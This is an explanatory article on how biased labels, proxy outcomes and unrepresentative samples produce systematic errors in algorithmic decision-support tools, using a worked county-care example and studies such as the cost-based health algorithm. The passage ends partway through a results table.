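# How flawed data produces systematic errors in AI decision-support systems, and how people can learn when to trust their recommendations

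## What is an AI decision-support system, and when is its error systematic?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, flag or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Judges use these systems when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, hospitals use them to spot patients with sepsis, and caseworkers use them when deciding who gets scarce housing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60 percent of the US population lived in places where courts used risk scores.

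Most of these systems work by prediction. Developers fit a statistical model to records of past cases and apply it to new people. Records always contain mistakes, many of which do little harm. The harmful ones are systematic errors, which skew in the same direction for an identifiable group or kind of case, so more data of the same kind does not remove them.

In several places, the law addresses how much the person must really decide. In the United States, some clinical software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it. The EU's highest court looked instead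 at how banks use credit scores. A score from the German company SCHUFA counts as an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). In the UK, since February 2026, the part of the *Data Protection Act 2018* that covers law enforcement has treated a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved.

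Practice is looser than any of these rules, so the same software can support people's decisions in one office and make the decisions itself in another. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*.

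### One case, from need to decision

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman in a village needs regular help at home. Her county wants to find people like her early and send them a nurse.

Whether she needs help is the *target outcome*, which is what the decision is about. The county has no direct record of it. Instead, an assessor makes a database entry after a doctor refers someone, and this entry is the *label*, the value that developers train the model to predict. Her village has no doctor, so nobody has referred her and her label is "no need". *Label bias* is a gap between label and target outcome that differs between groups. Here it arises before anyone has built a model.

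The *features* are the inputs, such as age, prescriptions and past hospital visits. They can be wrong in the same way as the label, since a person who rarely sees a doctor has few prescriptions on file and so looks healthy. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) classifies both faults as measurement bias. In its example, managers who watch one group of factory workers more closely record more errors in that group. A feature can also be a *shortcut*, which predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. For example, a clinic's code could be a shortcut if that clinic happens to refer every patient.

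The *training sample* comes next. It consists of the people whose records the developers use. If the county draws it from clinic patients, it will include few villagers, which is *sampling bias*. Sometimes an earlier decision removes people from the sample, a problem called *selective labels*. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of defendants whom a judge kept in jail. They had no opportunity to be rearrested, so developers of pretrial risk tools typically leave them out of the training data.

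From the sample the developers fit a *score*, an estimate of the probability that the label is positive for someone with given features:

score(x) = P(label = 1 | features = x)

The formula predicts the label rather than the need. Even with good records, fitting can add a fault when developers use one formula for groups in which the same feature means different things. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Its levels differ across ethnic groups.

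The county cannot visit everyone, so it sets a *threshold* and flags people who score above 15 percent. Developers often choose a threshold by checking it against labels, so bad labels can distort the threshold as well as the model's training. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, a mammography study from 2025, reports tests in which the labels of the largest subgroup were biased during training. The share of that subgroup's positive cases that the model caught fell only slightly when the threshold was set on clean labels, but fell to 52 percent when it was set on biased labels.

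The system gives the woman a score of 12 percent. The *recommendation* on the caseworker's screen is "no visit", and the caseworker makes the *decision*. Trust, as Lee and See (2004) use the word in *Trust in automation*, is the caseworker's attitude or belief about how well the system will perform. Reliance is acting on the recommendation, so a caseworker who doubts the score but follows it to clear the queue relies on the system without trusting it.

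People can also misuse a sound score, as when courts base the length of a sentence partly on a tool's prediction of future crime. The decision can also create a *feedback loop*. If no nurse visits the woman, no assessor records her need, and next year's training data will again list her as healthy.

### Random and systematic error

Now widen the case to two groups of 1,000 people, one in the town and one in the villages. Each contains 200 people in need. Referral works well in the town, where 90 percent of real need reaches the database, and badly in the villages, where 60 percent does. The records therefore show 180 people in need in the town and 120 in the villages:

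town: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

villages: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

A model that learns these records perfectly predicts 18 percent for the town and 12 percent for the villages, when the true figure is 20 percent for both. If place of residence were the only feature, a threshold of 15 percent would flag everyone in the town and nobody in the villages, so a modest distortion in the records would decide who gets a visit.

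Clerks in another county are merely careless, and in each group they miss 20 people who need help and list 20 who do not. The files again hold the wrong names, but they show 200 people in need in each group, so the rate is right. The errors will not cancel exactly in every batch of files, but over many batches they nearly do. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, makes the same distinction. It defines systematic error as error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error varies unpredictably, and its average is generally assumed to be zero.

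More data reduces random error but not systematic error. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n people is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 1,000 villagers, the county estimates 12 percent, give or take about 1 point. With 100,000, the estimate is still 12 percent, but the margin shrinks to about 0.1 points. The true rate is 20 percent, so both estimates are 8 points too low, and the larger sample makes the county more confident in the wrong figure.

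Suresh and Guttag illustrate the same point with a story about two colleagues. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women than men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because it had lacked examples of them. Her co-worker has a model that rates female job candidates too low. He also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings that people gave the candidates, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

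With enough data, random noise in the label averages out if its mean is zero. But random noise in a *feature* weakens the relationship that the model finds, and a larger sample does not restore it, so Suresh and Guttag's statement that purely random noise averages out given enough data is a little too broad.

A difference in label error between groups carries over into their scores only to the extent that the model can tell the groups apart. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that when a model perfectly estimates a distorted label, the gap between groups' scores depends on the gap that true labels would have produced, the difference in average label error, and how strongly the features reveal group membership. In the county, true labels would have produced no gap. The label error is 2 points in the town and 8 in the villages, and residence fully identifies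 the group, so the whole 6-point difference passes into the scores. If the features revealed nothing about residence, the model would give both groups the average, 15 percent. Everyone's need would then be understated by 5 points, but the error would no longer favour the town.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this on medical images. In eleven pairings of a dataset with a patient characteristic such as age or sex, they relabelled a random 25 percent of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on clean data. They also measured how well a classifier could identify a patient's group from the image, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.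 They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the score was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the score rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

### Why a test on held-out records finds no fault

Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of training. In the county, those records have the same gaps as the training records. The model predicts 12 percent for villagers and passes the test because the held-out records also show 12 percent. Jones and Glocker note more generally that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data or on a matching validation set, would reflect the bias of the dataset.

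Researchers who work on image segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or an object, call this the "biased ruler" effect. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) demonstrates it for differences between age groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measures it using face photographs with deliberately corrupted labels. When the corruption level rose from 50 to 75 percent, the gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points, which made the model look fairer. Measured against clean labels, the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The corrupted labels therefore overstated the gap at 50 percent corruption and understated it at 75 percent, and nobody could have known which without the clean labels.

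Testing a model against labels made by another model can make it look more accurate than it is. In *False Confidence* (2026), a study of neck-spine scans, the same predictions scored about 0.97 for overlap (1 is a perfect match) against labels made by a second model, but about 0.89 against labels drawn by experts. The two models had partly learned from the same expert labels, so they resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. These are all imaging tasks, where an expert can draw a clean label at some cost. To get clean labels for need, a county would have to assess people nobody had referred.

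### Calibration and error rates

*Score calibration* means that predicted and observed frequencies agree. Of all the people with a score of 20 percent, about 20 percent should turn out positive, and this should hold in each group:

P(positive | score = s, group = a) = s

Against the records, the county's simple model is perfectly calibrated: it predicts 12 percent for villagers and 120 in 1,000 are on file. Against real need it is 8 points too low in the villages and 2 points too low in the town. (A US health algorithm that predicted cost in place of need looked well calibrated across racial groups for just this reason, until researchers checked it against health.)

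Calibration describes scores. Once a threshold turns scores into flags, there are two ways to be wrong:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

false negative rate = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives)

The first is the share of people without need whom the system flags, and the second is the share of people in need whom it misses. Suppose the county adds features that let the model tell individuals apart. It now flags five in six people recorded as in need and 5 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that the model can't distinguish people whose need was never recorded from anyone else without an entry.

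| | Town, against records | Town, against real need | Villages, against records | Villages, against real need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In need, flagged (true positives) | 150 | 151 | 100 | 104 |
| In need, not flagged (false negatives) | 30 | 49 | 20 | 96 |
| Not in need, flagged (false positives) | 41 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| Not in need, not flagged (true negatives) | 779 | 760 | 836 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
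| False negative rate | 16.7% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 48% |

For villagers, the actual false positive rate is 40/(40 + 760), or 5 percent, and the actual false negative rate is 96/(96 + 104), or 48 percent. An auditor with only the records would find identical error rates in the two groups. Accuracy, the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly, is even more misleading. Measured against the records, it is 92.9 percent in the town and 93.6 percent in the villages, so the system appears to work slightly better for villagers, the group it serves worse.

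### Two senses of "bias"

People who call a system like the county's "biased" may mean that its data or model departs systematically from the intended target, which is the statistical sense, or that it treats a group unfairly, which is the everyday sense. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) separates the two by using "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the moral judgement of it. The ISO/IEC 24027 standard, quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), defines bias more broadly than either sense, as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This definition covers any classifier that works as intended.

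Both senses apply in the county. The records understate need in the villages, so villagers get fewer visits than townspeople with the same need. If referral worked equally badly everywhere, only one sense would apply. With 70 percent of need on file in both places, the model would predict 14 percent for each group. This error would still be systematic and would lead the county to hire too few nurses, but it would not favour the town.

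A system can also be unfair without statistical error. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias, yet crime rates would still reflect social injustice, including in what the law defines as a crime. A model could match such data exactly and still be an unjust basis for deciding whom to jail. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but Mitchell and colleagues' argument is more convincing. The disagreement matters in practice because better records cannot repair an unfairness that is already recorded correctly.

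Unequal error rates do not prove that the data are bad. Suppose two new groups of 1,000 people each have flawless records, and everyone receives a correctly calibrated score of either 60 percent or 10 percent. In the first group 500 people have the high score, and in the second 200 do. If the system flags everyone with the high score, the false positive rate is 200/650, or 31 percent, in the first group and 80/800, or 10 percent, in the second. The gap comes entirely from the difference in how common the outcome is.

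This arithmetic was behind the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among people labelled high-risk, about the same proportion of each race went on to be rearrested. Both were right. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a score cannot be calibrated within groups and also have equal error rates across them unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the prediction is perfect. But both sides counted rearrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what the defendant did.

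## What happens when the recorded label is not what matters?

The county in the example tried to record need, but developers often have no record of the outcome they want to predict. They train the model on a *proxy label* instead, which is a substitute they do have data for, such as spending in place of illness or arrests in place of crime. A model can predict a proxy label very well and still put the wrong people at the top of the list. The best-documented case is the US health algorithm that predicted cost.

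### Cost in place of illness

US hospitals and insurers use commercial scoring tools to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) linked the inputs, label and scores of one widely used algorithm to the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

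The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It used these to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

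At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the two groups had nearly the same medical costs at each score. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5 percent they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the algorithm against cost, its own label, would therefore have found it well calibrated.

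Both findings hold because Black patients' care costs less than that of equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers such as transport and childcare, patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They drew these explanations from earlier research and did not test them.

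A simple comparison of spending would not have raised suspicion either. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, since the distortion was in the label.

To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

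Cost was a defensible label because the programme aimed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. But evidence on such programmes indicates that they do not lower total costs. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, so predicted total spending was a poor guide even to how much money the programme might save.

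Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
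| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than 5 percentage points on the first two measures, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the Black share nearly doubles from the first model to the last. A count of diagnosed conditions is itself a proxy, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. If that affects Black patients more, even 26.7 percent is too low.

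Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so they had a chance to correct the score, but they corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had kept its enrolment rate at each score but drawn the patients at random, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients were also not noticeably sicker, accounting for 3.3 percent of all chronic conditions, against 3.4 percent for a random draw. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised that share to 6.4 percent, and the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black to 26.9 percent. Doctors were not entirely free to choose, because eligibility also depended on factors such as the practice site and continuous insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small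 part of the bias, which is generous because the figures are also consistent with no correction at all.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version whose label combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Later work supports the change of label, at least for high-risk patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three kinds of label using a measure of how learnable each group's data are. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed clearly on this measure under both cost labels, but the difference disappeared under the chronic-conditions label. Among lower-risk patients, the difference remained under all three labels. Guidance in *Tackling algorithmic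 bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that dataset makers document how they produced each label and highlight risky labels, including proxies.

### How a label departs from its target

Cost measures something other than need. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of five faults that can make a label differ from the outcome people care about.

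| Fault | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label measures something systematically different from the target outcome | Managers' reviews stand in for job performance |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | A struggling student gets a tutor and passes, so the data make similar students look safe |
| Selective labels | The outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | Courts see rearrests only among defendants whom judges released |
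| Selection bias | Past decision-makers chose people non-randomly, so some groups are over- or under-represented in the outcome data | Judges released fewer people from one group |
| Confounding | Past decision-makers used information that the model lacks and that also predicts the outcome | A doctor chose a treatment after seeing a heart tracing that is missing from the data |

Measurement error can affect any system, but the other faults arise only when a decision changes the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it, as it does in most real uses of decision support. These faults are largely absent from laboratory studies that ask people to judge a fixed fact, such as the nutritional content of a meal.

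Several faults can occur together. In the health programme, enrolment could improve a patient's health while raising the cost of their primary care, so both the target (health) and the label (cost) would partly reflect earlier enrolment decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out a large effect of enrolment on their health measures. Guerdan and colleagues warn that where such effects are large, a model trained on past outcomes will underestimate the risk of the people who respond best to help.

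Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. Developers first choose a label to represent the target outcome (measurement), then fit a model to predict that label (prediction). Tests on held-out records check only the prediction step. The measurement step is often left implicit. Five of the methods for combining human and machine judgement that Guerdan and colleagues surveyed assume that the label and the target are the same.

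The Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on child welfare tools, isolates the measurement step. We suppose that a model predicts the label perfectly, then identify what would still be wrong. With the health algorithm, nearly everything would be, because a perfect forecast of cost would still rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

Another check is to train a model on one proxy and test how well it predicts others, but a model can pass this check and still be flawed. In the health data, the cost model identified patients with many chronic conditions reasonably well, and the problem appeared only when the researchers compared racial groups.

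The gap between label and target also affects how researchers judge the people who use these systems. A doctor who enrols a sick patient with a low cost score may be right that the patient needs care, even if the patient's costs turn out to be low. A study that grades decisions against cost would count the enrolment as the doctor's error.

### Why uneven noise does more harm

*Label noise* is the general name for recorded labels that differ from the truth. For a yes-or-no label such as need, two rates describe it. Let m be the share of people in need whom the record misses, and f the share of people not in need whom it wrongly lists. Suppose that, within a group, these mistakes have nothing to do with a person's other features. Someone whose true probability of need is p then gets this score from a model that fits the records perfectly:

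score = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f) × p

If m and f are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, the score still rises with p. Noise moves the scores closer together but doesn't change their order, so a county that visits the 100 people with the highest scores will still visit the same 100. If the county instead visits everyone above a fixed threshold, noise can change who gets a visit, because the scores may all fall below it.

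When the rates differ between groups, the order changes too. In the county, m was 10 percent in the town and 40 percent in the villages, and f was zero. With the threshold at 15 percent, a townsperson gets a visit if their true probability of need is above 16.7 percent, while a villager's must be above 25 percent. A villager whose probability is between those figures gets no visit, although a townsperson with the same probability would.

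Experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) show that, as with the medical images, the harm depends on how strongly the features reveal the group.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, work out how far equal error rates on the records can mislead. Their formula uses the true positive rate, the share of people in need whom the system flags. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates on the records, then

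real gap in true positive rates = |recorded true positive rate − recorded false positive rate| × |difference in m|

The county's second model had a recorded true positive rate of 83.3 percent and a recorded false positive rate of 5 percent in both places. The formula multiplies the difference between those rates, 78.3 percent, by the difference in m, 30 percent, which gives a gap of 23.5 points. This matches the system's results, as it missed 24.5 percent of needy townspeople and 48 percent of needy villagers. The gap would be zero if m were equal in the two places, but when m differs, a model that fits the records more closely widens the gap.

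The formula assumes that, among people with the same entry in the records, the model is no more likely to flag those who are really in need than those who are not. This is a strong assumption, and the county example was constructed to satisfy it. Suppose instead that in both places the people in need who were missing from the records had exactly the same features as the recorded ones. The model would then have flagged five in six of them too, and there would have been no gap in true positive rates. Real cases probably lie between these two. People who rarely see a doctor have little in their files, so the model will miss many of them, though not all.

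Requiring a model to have equal error rates across groups can make it less accurate when the labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues took Adult, a standard dataset drawn from US census records, and flipped 30 percent of the women's labels at random, leaving the men's labels correct. They trained one classifier normally and another with the requirement that true positive rates be equal for women and men. The requirement brought those rates within 2 percentage points of each other by making the classifier flag most people. The false positive rate for men rose from 47 to 84 percent. Accuracy fell from 91.6 to 88.3 percent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 percent for men. The noise was artificial and heavy, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to what would happen with real records, but the experiment shows that a fairness rule can reduce accuracy even for the group whose labels are correct.

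### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that this practice is sound if the label equals the target outcome plus noise unrelated to the features. When the label is a proxy for the target, an extra feature can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the target worse.

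A small example shows how. Let B be a person's criminal behaviour and Z the intensity of policing where they live. The two are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A court wants to predict B but has only arrests, which depend on both:

past record: X = B + Z

label, future arrests: Y = B + 2Z

A model that uses both X and Z can predict the label without error, because Y = X + Z. Its predictions therefore equal B + 2Z, and their correlation with behaviour is 1/√5, or 0.45. A model that uses only X predicts arrests less accurately but ranks people by their behaviour much more accurately. Its best prediction is 1.5X, which has a correlation with behaviour of 1/√2, or 0.71.

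The level of policing, Z, is a useful feature here. Behaviour B equals the record X minus Z, so a model trained on behaviour would subtract Z and recover B exactly. If two people have the same record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up that record. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests adds Z when it should subtract it.

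Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule that developers should exclude a feature if, among people with the same other features, its correlations with the proxy label and the true outcome have opposite signs. In the example, among people with the same X, the covariance of Z is +0.5 with the label and −0.5 with behaviour, so developers should exclude Z. Excluding such a feature guarantees a smaller average squared error when the model's prediction is linear in the feature. Here that error, measured against B, is 4 with Z and 2.5 without it.

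Including a feature can increase the error even when the signs agree. In the linear case, the formula behind the rule implies that a feature raises the error whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also simulated a more realistic version of the example, in which neighbourhood could affect behaviour as well as arrests. With their settings, the signs are opposite only when the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is below about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out gives the smaller error up to a correlation of about 0.38.

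Nobody observes the true outcome, so developers have to assume how a feature relates to it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate the offences. One model used age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The smaller model was better at identifying simulated offenders when the researchers assumed that people arrested in those districts offend less than others of the same age and record. The larger model was better when they assumed that those people offend sufficiently more. Developers cannot tell from arrest data alone which assumption is right.

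Health data allow a firmer test because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, built to resemble the real records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128 that described current health and left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Developers who have only cost to train on can still reduce the damage by choosing features carefully, although Obermeyer's results suggest that a better label fixes the problem more directly.

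### Letting experts choose the features

The exclusion rule gives developers no way to identify the harmful features when the target outcome is missing. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* offers a practical substitute, in which experts list the criteria that should matter and the model uses only those.

The test case was admission to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored 1,112 applications from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They created biased labels by adding points to men's scores and subtracting points from women's. The average shift ranged from 0 to 2.5 points each way. The researchers trained models on the biased labels, ranked the applicants with each model, and compared the top 20 percent from each ranking.

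The ordinary approach represents each application by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes from the wording. The researchers left out gender as a feature, but a model could still identify applicants' gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, scoring 0.996 out of 1 (guessing gives 0.5). When the bias was largest, almost no women remained in the top 20 percent, and the average true score of those selected also fell.

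For the alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items, such as grades in calculus, years of work in each sector and the strength of a referee's endorsement. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item. These scores predicted gender only weakly, at 0.617. Changing an applicant's apparent gender barely changed the predictions of models trained on the scores. The classes these models selected were the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores, whatever the size of the bias.

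Other fixes did less well. After names, pronouns and similar cues were removed, a model could still identify gender from the embeddings with a score of 0.813. Removing everything correlated with gender moved selection rates for men and women closer together, but it lowered the quality of the selection because the women in this pool had stronger applications on average. A third method averaged each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman. It selected fewer women than the rubric did because it removed a slight tilt towards women in the embedding model that did not reflect any bias in the officers' scores.

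The researchers also gave a model both the rubric and the embeddings. As expected from the exclusion rule, it predicted the biased label better than a model given only the rubric, but it predicted the true score less well.

The test favours the rubric because the researchers built the rubric from the scoring guide the officers had followed, so its items cover almost everything that determined the "true" score. The researchers partly addressed this concern by using first-year grades as the truth instead, and rubric models again chose better students than embedding models did. They also found similar patterns with other statistical models, a different embedding model and bias by race. But all the data came from one programme, and the bias was artificial. Writing the rubric also took repeated rounds of work with people who could say what they were looking for, and few caseworkers have a detailed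 guide to who needs help.

A rubric also cannot remove bias from the features it keeps. In another experiment, the researchers raised the labels of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric included these subjects, so the model learned to overvalue them. As the bias grew, the rubric model selected worse classes, eventually worse than the embedding model's. Changing applicants' apparent gender made almost no difference to the rubric model's predictions, so an audit based on that test would have missed the problem.

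## What happens when people are missing from the data or wrongly recorded?

Even if the county corrects every label for need, its training sample still contains 950 townspeople and only 50 villagers. Whether that harms the villagers depends mainly on whether the features mean the same thing in both places.

### When a small share of the sample causes error

In this example, the model uses a single feature, the number of prescriptions on file. Half the people in each place have many prescriptions and half have few. In the first case, 40 percent of people with many prescriptions and 10 percent of people with few need help, wherever they live. The model learns these rates almost entirely from townspeople, but they are also correct for villagers. Replacing all 50 villagers in the data with townspeople would not change the predictions.

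Now suppose villagers with few prescriptions are often people who cannot reach a doctor, and 30 percent of them need help. Among people with few prescriptions, the sample has 475 townspeople and 25 villagers, so a model without data on where people live predicts the same chance of needing help for all of them, (475 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.30)/500, or 11 percent.

| People with few prescriptions | True rate, town | True rate, villages | Prediction from 950 townspeople and 50 villagers | Prediction from 500 of each |
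|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation is the same | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Relation differs | 10% | 30% | 11% | 20% |

With a threshold of 15 percent, the county visits none of these villagers. Sampling equal numbers of villagers and townspeople would still produce a single estimate, 20 percent, which is too low for villagers and too high for townspeople. The model also needs data on where people live. With that data, it can estimate the villagers' rate separately, and a larger sample makes that estimate much more precise. An estimate of 30 percent has a standard error of 9 points when it is based on 25 villagers and 3 points when it is based on 250.

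Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this as a formula for a group's expected error:

error for group g ≈ σ²/(n_g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total number of cases. The first term shrinks only with more data from the group itself, the second shrinks with more data from anyone, and the third doesn't shrink with more data. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, σ is zero and only the total number of cases matters. If developers build a separate model for each group, τ is zero and data from other groups doesn't help.

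Many real cases lie in between. Suppose two groups share every slope in a linear model but have different baselines. The average squared error for a group is then the unavoidable noise multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of people from that group in the data, plus a small term that shrinks as the total number of people grows. Having only 50 villagers in the data adds 2 percent to their error, and having 5 adds 20 percent.

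A small group can warrant a larger share of the sample than its share of the population, although people commonly assume it deserves a small share because it contributes little to overall accuracy. If σ is the same for every group and p is 1, error across the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. With two groups, one that makes up 10 percent of the population should then supply √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9), or 25 percent, of the training data.

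Rolf and colleagues varied the proportions of different groups in five datasets while keeping the total number of cases fixed. With photographs of skin lesions, error across all patients rose sharply when fewer than 20 percent of the images came from people aged 55 or over. With census records, online courses and book reviews, the total number of cases appeared to matter more than the number from a particular group, although these estimates were unstable. Giving a scarce group's cases extra weight in training helped with the images, made little difference with the course and census data, and made the book-review model worse.

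Developers rarely know in advance whether a relationship in the data differs between groups. It can differ in one task and hardly at all in another, even for the same kind of people. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that, in US census data, knowing people's race or ethnicity improved predictions of public insurance coverage for nearly every group, but improved predictions of income much less.

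For neural networks, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose a way to check whether a larger share of the data would help a group before collecting more. They took models that had already had some training and trained them further ("fine-tuned" them) on eleven mixes of data, with a group's share ranging from 0 to 100 percent. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the new data contained only such patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if the new data contained none from it. Groups that had been scarce in the original training data, or on which the model had initially performed badly, often gained nothing from a larger share, so these usual explanations did not predict which groups would suffer.

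A better predictor was the distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts each image into. Alloula and colleagues measure this distance between cases with the same label, on a scale from 0 (the groups' representations have the same distribution) to 1 (they don't overlap). They prove that if the distance is at most ε and the representation stays fixed, changing the mix of groups can alter accuracy on a group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In two large radiology models, the distance was greatest between groups defined by technical attributes, such as the angle of the X-ray. Balancing the data by angle or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

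### Removing people compared with corrupting their labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels. They used seven datasets popular in fairness research, five tabular and two of medical images. They made eight comparisons, because they split one tabular dataset both by gender and by marital status. In each comparison, they altered only the training data for the historically disadvantaged group. They either removed members of that group or changed its positive labels to negative, in each case affecting 20, 80 or 100 percent of them. They then tested the models on unaltered data and repeated every experiment ten times.

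The table shows the average gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. The second column shows how well a classifier could identify a person's group from the other features (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Dataset and groups | Group identifiable | Data unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
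| Adult (income), men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
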